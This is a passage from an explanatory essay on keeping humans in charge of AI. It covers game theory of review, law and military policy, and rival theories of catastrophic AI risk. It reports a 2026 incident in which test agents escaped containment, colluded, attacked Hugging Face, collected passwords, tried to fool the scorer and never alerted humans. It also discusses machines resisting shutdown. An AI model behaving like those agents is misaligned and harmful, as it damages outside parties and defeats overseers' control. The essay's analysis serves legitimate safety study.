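| **Company keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps review, the company makes 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the company makes 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. The company therefore makes more by dropping review whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop review and make 2 each, although they would have made 3 each if both had kept it.

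Two competing companies may both know exactly how often their software goes wrong and still feel unable to act on that knowledge, so better evidence about machines won't always stop organisations from handing authority to them too early.

### What liability changes

Suppose courts hold any company that has dropped review liable for the accidents a reviewer would have prevented, and that this costs the company an average of 2 a year.

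| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Company drops review** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The company now earns more by keeping review than by dropping it: 3 rather than 2 if the rival keeps review, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival doesn't. Dropping review used to earn exactly 1 more in either case, so any expected cost above 1 for dropping it would be enough to make keeping it more profitable.

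But the company responds to the cost it expects, which may not be the true cost. If a serious accident would cost it $20 million and has a 1 in 10 chance each year, the expected annual cost is $2 million. Managers who think the chance is 1 in 40 will expect a cost of only $500,000 and drop review anyway. Managers who know the true odds will do the same if their company has only $5 million to lose. Compulsory insurance would help when a company has too little to lose. It would also help when managers underestimate the risk, if the insurer estimates it better.

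Companies that compete year after year may also restrain each other without a court. Suppose each keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other drops it. A company that drops review then gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it loses overall unless it values next year's dollar at less than 50 cents today. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. An outsider can count a rival's drones but can't easily tell whether its dispatchers really look at the flights they approve.

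### Structural risk

If drones from the two companies collide after both have dropped review, investigators may find that the software performed to specification and that the managers made choices most managers would have made. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls this kind of danger structural risk. It arises from the way AI interacts with incentives, imbalances of power and chains of mutual reaction, and may involve no single fault. Kilian sorts such risks by where the chain begins:

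- Antecedent structural causes are pressures that already exist, as when a company releases a model before testing it properly because a competitor is close behind.
- Antecedent AI system causes are changes that the technology itself sets off. For example, better AI analysis of sensor data might reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cases where each side's reaction provokes the other. Companies cut corners to stay ahead, governments invest more for the sake of national security, and the extra money speeds up the commercial race.

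American restrictions on chip exports are one of Kilian's examples of such a loop. The United States wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China, but the restrictions also created a black market and accelerated China's own chip-making.

Kilian admits that which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem, and that structural risk is perhaps better understood as a perspective than as a separate class of harm. The paper also doesn't measure how large the risk is, and its choice of historical examples is a little one-sided. Kilian recalls that unrestricted submarine warfare seemed unthinkable until Germany adopted it in the First World War and others followed. But the European powers held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War and largely refrained from using them on each other's armies. Rivals can leave a weapon unused for years if each expects the other to retaliate.

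Military competition is harder to restrain than commercial competition because no court can hold both sides liable, and neither side can inspect the other's software. Kilian describes a state that puts untested AI into its strategic defences because it doubts its rival will hold back. The usual justification for military autonomy is speed. According to Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, British doctrine expected the emphasis in confined, fast-moving situations to be on "high tempo through automation and autonomy". If missiles arrive every 5 seconds and a crew needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can engage only one missile in four.

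That is a strong argument for automatic defence against missiles. It is a weaker argument for automating decisions about whom to attack, because a commander often has hours to decide and a mistake could start a war. Armies may still find it hard to keep the two separate, since a defence that fires first at a suspected launcher is also attacking.

### Authority without responsibility

US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft and also the final authority over it. Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace department at Penn State University, argues that automation has separated responsibility from authority. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she said that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. This applies to remote pilots too. While the machine has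 authority, it operates on its own and the pilot has to watch for problems, which people do badly.

Pritchett also objects to the habit of blaming accidents on pilots. Just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots couldn't resolve, but crews successfully handle technical problems on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights. She wants machines that detect their own limits and signal when they need help, which would give the person responsible a better chance of exercising authority.

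The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

After the Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

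Blame is easier to assign when a supervisor could not have intervened at all. The dispatcher, for example, was warned 10 seconds too late to save a drone, and punishing her wouldn't make other dispatchers react faster. Her employer chose how many drones she watches, and the developer chose when the software gives a warning. Either could have prevented the crash, so they should share the blame.

In practice, the answer depends on the country and the kind of case. Civil courts commonly make employers pay for their employees' negligence and manufacturers pay for defective products, so an injured person can sue someone other than the dispatcher. But the dispatcher can more easily be the only one to face a criminal charge or lose her job.

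In the two-firm game, liability preserves serious human review only if the company bears the cost. If the company can pass more than half of the blame to the dispatcher, its expected cost falls from 2 to below 1, and dropping serious review becomes profitable again. It might still keep her in the job, approving flights faster than anyone could check them, because a nominal reviewer is a cheap way to protect the company in court.

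### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with this problem. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A supervisor must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
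5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

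The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Until then, a company that drops human review risks no fine under Article 14. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Gardhouse and her co-authors doubt that the Act will suit AI agents even then. It is designed for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release and whose developers and users have clearly separate duties, but an agent may pick up new tools and tasks as it works. Many agents won't count as high-risk, because the Act sorts systems largely by their intended use. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Running a vending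 machine isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have applied.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It omits the yearly independent audit required by an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York City requires automated hiring software to be audited for bias between groups of applicants, but the audit doesn't test whether a recruiter could realistically overrule the software.

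Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. The latest public version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before use.

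The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon may be exercising an appropriate level of judgement, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. This wording permits missile defences that would be useless if each shot needed approval. The department also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and it can revise its own directive.

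### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who sets such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

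On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on improving their reliability, but said it had not accepted.

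The department said it didn't want such weapons either. Breaking Defense reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose but would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The Pentagon later accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and Hegseth accused the company of seeking veto power over the military.

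If both sides meant what they said, they agreed about what Claude should do at present but disagreed about who could change that. Anthropic wanted a contract that required the department to get the company's consent before handing lethal decisions to Claude, while the department wanted one that let it do so whenever the law and its own directive allowed.

The department's best evidence of an Anthropic veto is Under Secretary Emil Michael's court declaration about a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That would be unworkable for missile defence. Anthropic's best evidence against a veto is that its restrictions existed only in a contract. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. By the time the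 district court ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised in early March under two different laws. The courts have split over them:

| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
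| Law | A 2010 procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Designation upheld by 2 to 1 |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, citing its refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The district court had given that incident little weight because the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic quickly helped solve the problem. A soldier might still worry about a model that needs an adjustment before it will answer.

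Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

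Michael's account of Anthropic's restrictions has grown broader. The district court had recorded only two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development.

### Does competition always win?

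Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. In the two-firm game, he corresponds to a customer who penalizes a company for keeping review. If the penalty is 2, a company that keeps review makes 1 instead of 3 when its rival also keeps it, and loses 1 when the rival doesn't. Dropping review then earns the company 3 more than keeping it, up from 1 without the penalty, so liability would have to exceed 3 to outweigh the gain.

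Rivals did take the opportunity. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. But Anthropic was able to keep its two restrictions because most of its customers were outside the military. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. By the time of Michael's interview, Anthropic had gone public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company with the Pentagon as its main customer might well have signed.

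Several companies also held back their own models in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused more training, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

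These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent companies from pausing, but they don't show that companies will accept a long delay. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. By November it was describing how its staff had worked on another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pauses also followed incidents that had alarmed the company and the public, so they don't show that it would pause for a danger nobody has seen yet.

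Anthropic's own conduct has been mixed. In the same week that it refused Hegseth's demand, a new version of its safety policy took effect that follows the reasoning of the two-firm game. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match that promise. Evaluators could make restraint easier to sustain, because each company could better judge whether the others were keeping their word. But these promises are voluntary and don't bind competitors that haven't made them.

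### What delay costs

Holding back autonomous systems can also lead to deaths, such as that of a soldier on a route that a robot could have cleared. Krause reports that the British Ministry of Defence wants these systems partly to keep its people out of danger, for instance when clearing explosives. Krause also concedes that human soldiers make mistakes when exhausted and sometimes commit crimes, so keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee a humane decision.

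A country that delays may also lose an advantage it can't easily recover. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The appeals court took a similar view in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

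Opponents of the designation also appeal to national advantage. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials who say that the government may lose access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cybersecurity skills, if it excludes the company. They also fear that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. Punishing a careful supplier can also slow a country down, so the need for speed doesn't settle whether to keep a safeguard.

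For civilian machines, the harms of waiting and of deploying early are easier to compare. Suppose a new system would prevent 100 deaths a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 500 people. Another year of testing would cut that chance to 2%. Waiting would prevent 0.08 × 500 = 40 deaths from the fault on average, but 100 people would die whom the system would have saved, so waiting does more harm than good. If the fault could kill 5,000 people, waiting would prevent 400 deaths on average and would be the better choice. A company can usually estimate from trials how many deaths a system would prevent, but it may have no data on how many the worst fault would cause.

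The two-firm game also depended on the assumption that review was worth having. If the software became so reliable that each company made 3.5 without reviewers, a law requiring reviewers would leave both companies worse off. Their customers would be worse off too, unless the reviewers were still catching harm that doesn't appear in the companies' profits.

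## Do the worst outcomes come from weak machines or capable ones?

If the main danger is brittle software, the delivery company should want better software as soon as possible, but if the main danger is capable software that pursues the wrong goal, better software could make matters worse. The software could also do everything its owners ask and still leave the people of the town with less say over their lives. These dangers call for different precautions, so a planner has to decide how much weight to give each.

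### The argument from trusted incompetence

Cummings, Scharre, Hawley and others have supplied most of the parts of this argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Machines stay brittle. However well they do in familiar conditions, they fail badly in some that nobody tested.
2. People overrate machines, because they mostly see them succeed.
3. Authority follows belief. People let a machine act alone if they think it can cope.
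4. Failures spread through copies of the same software and through systems that depend on each other, often before anyone can step in.
5. So the worst cases come from machines that people trusted with more than they could handle.

Weak machines can cause very bad outcomes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches and reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. If the Soviet Union had let the system order retaliation by itself, the sensor error could have started a nuclear war.

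The premises vary in strength. METR's measurements suggest that machines are getting more reliable at any given task, although people also keep giving them harder ones. The third premise has exceptions, since a company under pressure from a rival may hand over authority to software it doesn't trust. The larger problem is that the fifth step, the conclusion, doesn't follow from the first four. They show that trusting incompetent machines can cause disasters, but not that nothing else causes worse ones.

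The answer also depends on whether "worst" means the most total harm or the largest single disaster. Suppose breakdowns of brittle machines kill 1,000 people a year, and a machine that permanently escaped human control would kill all 8 billion. The escape would kill more people per year on average if its yearly chance were above 1 in 8 million. Nobody can measure a chance that small or show that the true chance is smaller. The same is true of a nuclear war started by a faulty sensor, so averages like these don't settle the dispute.

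### Capable machines with the wrong goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that the usual way of building AI is unsafe, and becomes more so as the AI improves. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, but they can't write down everything people care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also argues that a machine can resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't complete a task such as fetching coffee once it is off.

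Suppose the delivery company tells its software to minimise late parcels. Weak software finds shorter routes, but more capable software might detect that many parcels are late because the dispatcher grounded a drone, and stop her orders from reaching the drones.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In 2017 he and three colleagues used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why this uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. Suppose a drone above a garden puts a 60% chance on the landing being worth 10 to the household and a 40% chance on it being worth −10. Landing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and flying away is worth 0. If the drone lets a dispatcher decide, and she always knows whether the landing is good, only the good landings go ahead, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A drone that was certain the landing was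 good would gain nothing by asking her.

The remedy depends on the dispatcher's judgement. If she is wrong in a share *p* of cases, letting her decide is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*. That exceeds 2 only if *p* is below 40%. So if a supervisor loses her skill, a capable machine also has less incentive to obey her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that engineers can choose a machine's goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow a modern AI more than they write it, adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well. The AI may end up pursuing something that only loosely resembles what they rewarded. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a superintelligent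 machine with an equally odd goal would have uses for the Earth's resources and no reason to leave any for us. They expect that humanity would get no second attempt, and they want governments to stop the research.

The best reason for ranking this danger above brittleness is that the harm can be harder to stop. Drones with a bad update keep doing harm until the dispatcher grounds them, but they don't resist her. A machine that would fail at its goal if she stopped it has a reason to delay her, by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere.

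The argument is based on how an ideal goal-seeker would behave. Real AI systems may instead have a jumble of half-formed tendencies, and developers may catch the worst of these in weaker systems, while mistakes still do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on a machine too weak to defeat us may fail on one that can. They could be right, but if every success so far is uninformative, their warning is hard to test.

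### Machines that work while people lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by machines. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed human labour and thought to function. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a strong interest in keeping them healthy and educated. If it depended on taxes from AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to care what they thought.

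In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push that share down. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. People will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so employers will need the machines even more. Governments could intervene, but the firms that gain from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures could leave people permanently unable to steer the economy or the state.

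Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which people get 60. Twenty years later it produces 1,000 and people get 100. They are richer but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 60% to 10% and someone or something else now controls most of the economy. If competition from AI firms has also raised the prices of land, energy and food tenfold, necessities that used to cost people 20 now cost 200. People are then absolutely disempowered, because they can no longer afford those necessities even though the economy is ten times larger.

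Making each machine obedient wouldn't prevent this. Every drone could do exactly what its owner wanted while the town's drivers lost their wages and then their bargaining power. It could also happen without anyone overrating the machines, since managers who replace people may be right that the software is better.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect the trend but doesn't estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, sometimes implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. The 60% also held steady through a century of tractors, assembly lines and computers, as workers kept finding new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over particular tasks, while AI may come to replace human thinking almost everywhere. That difference is real, but it again depends on how far AI progresses.

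Gradual loss of control may not require excellent machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their features, lists competence as "variable" for this risk. Mediocre software can displace people if it is cheap enough. A town that had let its drivers go would depend on software that fails in storms. In that case, gradual disempowerment and trusted incompetence would make each other worse.

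### Two imagined systems

A group of human factors researchers around Paul Salmon and Scott McLean, at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, has tried to identify the dangers of general AI more systematically. They study systems that don't exist yet with methods that engineers use on existing workplaces.

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, studied an imaginary combat drone run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). They used a method called broken nodes, which would work roughly like this at the delivery company:

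1. Draw a map of the system. At the top are its purposes, such as delivering parcels. Below them are the values people judge it by, such as safety and quiet, then its functions, and at the bottom physical things such as batteries.
2. Take one item on the map, called a node, and suppose that it fails.
3. Write down what this would do to the rest of the map, and go on to the next node.

The most critical risks they found arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other things people valued or became too intelligent for people to manage, not when it performed poorly.

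Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined this with a second method, broken links, and sorted the drone's risks into five types:

- sub-optimal performance, where the drone does its job badly
- goal alignment, where it pursues goals that conflict with what people want
- super-intelligence, where it outgrows its supervisors
- over-control, or control taken too far
- enfeeblement, where people lose abilities by relying on it.

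They think that existing procedures for designing military equipment can deal with most of the performance risks. Goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to safety management and require controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the organisations around it.

The best description of broken links is in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, in which McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an AGI called MILTON that manages all the traffic in one Australian state around 2050. Over several workshops they drew three networks: the tasks to be done, the 33 people, organisations and machines involved (including MILTON), and the 41 kinds of information they exchange. Then they broke the links one at a time. If crash data never reach MILTON, for instance, it doesn't learn about new kinds of crash, and the roads stay dangerous.

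They identified 363 risks this way. The numbers in the table don't add up to the totals because one risk can belong to several categories and the table shows only some of them.

| Kind of risk | From broken links between tasks | From broken links between MILTON and others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 |
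| MILTON protects itself | 1 | 2 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 |

Ordinary poor performance accounts for far more of the risks than loss of control, which makes up about 6%. This doesn't contradict the drone study, because the counts don't measure how likely or harmful each risk is, and one escape might matter more than a hundred traffic jams. The drone study's ranking therefore rests on its researchers' judgement of severity, which the counts can't confirm.

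The escapes also follow from what the researchers assumed. In one of the 21, MILTON's objectives fail to reach it, and McLean and colleagues think it might then choose its own and leave human control. If the same link broke today, traffic-light software would stop or repeat its last plan. MILTON behaves differently because they imagined a machine that can set its own goals, and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to avoid being switched off. The studies therefore can't be evidence for that thesis. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the team has validated the networks or the risks.

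People can easily mistake a hypothetical scenario about a machine for a test result. In 2023 a speaker at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit described a simulated test in which a drone attacked its operator for vetoing its strikes. Willison (2023) quoted the story and then had to add that it was a thought experiment.

Such studies are more useful for finding where a dangerous machine would do damage if someone built one. MILTON, for example, would have no direct link to cyclists and pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps and social media. McLean and colleagues realised that it could use the same channels to turn the public against human drivers. A road authority could act on that now by deciding who may send messages in its name.

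Operators of uncrewed combat aircraft already face a version of this problem. According to War on the Rocks, the US Air Force is giving them these aircraft without guidance on how to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". If a drone leaves its route, it may have spotted a threat, its navigation may have failed, or it may be pursuing a goal nobody gave it. These cases may look the same on the screen, but the operator should leave the drone alone in the first, take over in the second and cut off its access in the third.

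### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a good test case because the agents' reasoning and OpenAI's decisions are on record. OpenAI investigated it and also allowed an investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

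The test measured how well agents could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without the internet. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a code word. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to message each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

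The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, not for the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any code word without solving the task. But they had read a description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the word, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

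In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts don't support Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, made in July, that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data under a pretext of research. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

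*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

The argument from trusted incompetence explains OpenAI's side of this quite well. The company had tested the barriers around the agents and believed they would hold. It didn't run the monitoring it used on many of its other systems. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

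Weakness also explains some of the agents' behaviour. They acted for days on a false belief about the scorer, rather like the drone with the March map. But truly weak agents would have failed the impossible tasks and stopped. The attack required hundreds of agents that could find unknown flaws in two companies' systems, divide the work and learn from each other's failures.

Russell's account fits the agents better. Training had rewarded them for passing tests, which isn't the same as doing what the tester wants. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. Some agents also began collecting passwords and access simply because these might be useful to the group, which is what Russell and Bostrom would expect of machines with almost any goal.

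The evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's bleaker forecast is mixed. Many agents did risky experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. That is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, unless the group was preserving itself. The agents often wrote about evading automatic checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. They also argued about ethics and email etiquette, so they don't look much like a single mind with a plan. But hundreds of them ended up working towards a goal no human had chosen, although most had presumably started with their assigned tasks.

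One detail of the investigation fits gradual disempowerment, though that idea explains almost nothing about a five-day attack. The records were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also say they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without it.

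Several different changes would probably have prevented the attack:

- If the agents had been much weaker, they couldn't have got out.
- If training had taught them to stop and report an impossible task, they would have had no reason to try.
- If OpenAI had been running its current monitoring, it says it would have had a warning more than a day before the breach. (It improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so this may be generous.)

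People who take capable, imperfectly trained agents for granted will blame the monitoring, while those who think barriers always leak will blame the training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

The incident can't show which kind of failure leads to the worst outcomes, because its outcome was fairly mild. The agents took a limited amount of private data and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The independent investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, could redact non-public information from their report, and gave them six days on its premises.

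### Can overconfidence explain everything?

One way to reconcile the rival accounts is to say that every route to disaster involves an overconfident belief about a machine, though the beliefs differ. The Patriot crews overrated their system's competence. In the Loss of Control scenario, executives overrate how good their AI's goals are. OpenAI overrated its containment.

This is partly true, because even a very capable machine with bad goals has to get access from somewhere, and usually someone granted it or thought a barrier would hold. People also misread success in the same way each time. A year without a crash, a disobedient act or an escape is evidence about that year's conditions, but next year's machine may be more capable or face a harder task. Asking for evidence before granting authority would therefore help in all three cases.

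But people who are overconfident about containment have usually underrated the machine. OpenAI's engineers expected their barriers to hold because they didn't foresee how good the agents would be at finding flaws. A manager who followed the original advice and assumed her machines were worse than they looked might make the same mistake. Calling both errors overconfidence hides the fact that they need opposite corrections.

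The wider claim is also in danger of becoming impossible to refute. After any disaster, one can find somebody who thought it wouldn't happen. To be worth testing, the claim has to exclude something. A fair standard would be that overconfidence caused a disaster only if:

1. people held the belief beforehand, and there is some record of it
2. evidence available at the time pointed the other way
3. a belief that fitted the evidence would have changed the decision.

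Suppose a company can save $200,000 by testing its agents without monitoring, and an escape would cost it $10 million. Its manager puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000, so she expects a loss of $10,000 and goes ahead. If the evidence supported 1 in 20, the expected loss was $500,000 and she should have kept the monitoring. If the agents escape, her overconfidence will have caused it. A manager at a second company knows the chance is 1 in 20, but skipping the monitoring will get his product out before a rival's and earn the company $1 million. He goes ahead too, and if his agents escape, overconfidence won't be the cause. His decision might even be right for the company while leaving most of the damage to other people.

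By this standard, OpenAI's trust in its containment was probably overconfident. It had tested the barriers, and it had evidence from late May that agents were getting past its restrictions. But the people with the evidence were not the people running the response, so one could equally call this a failure to pass on information. It is less clear whether OpenAI was overconfident about its agents' goals, because it already knew that its models cheated on tests and was working to prevent it.

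Gradual disempowerment doesn't meet the standard at all, since a manager can replace people with software while knowing exactly how good the software is. Extending the claim to cover society's overconfidence in its institutions would mean it was no longer about machines, and would make it too broad to help a planner decide what to check.

### Evidence that would separate the views

Some future observations would fit one view much better than the others:

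| View | Would favour it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted incompetence | The worst incidents involve machines that misread their situation, and they become milder as reliability improves | Severe incidents in which the machine understood the situation and its supervisors had not overrated it |
| Capable machines with the wrong goal | More capable models break rules more often on the same tasks, knowingly, and resist correction | Training to stop and ask for help keeps working as models improve, even when they think nobody is watching |
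| Gradual disempowerment | People's share of income and their influence on policy fall for years while machines work well and accidents stay rare | AI does most cognitive work, yet voters and workers still get their way about as often as before |

Companies would have to collect much of this evidence themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to log incidents systematically and, in serious cases, to investigate what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. An investigator who knew only that agents had left their test environment couldn't tell whether they were confused or were capable agents pursuing the wrong goal.

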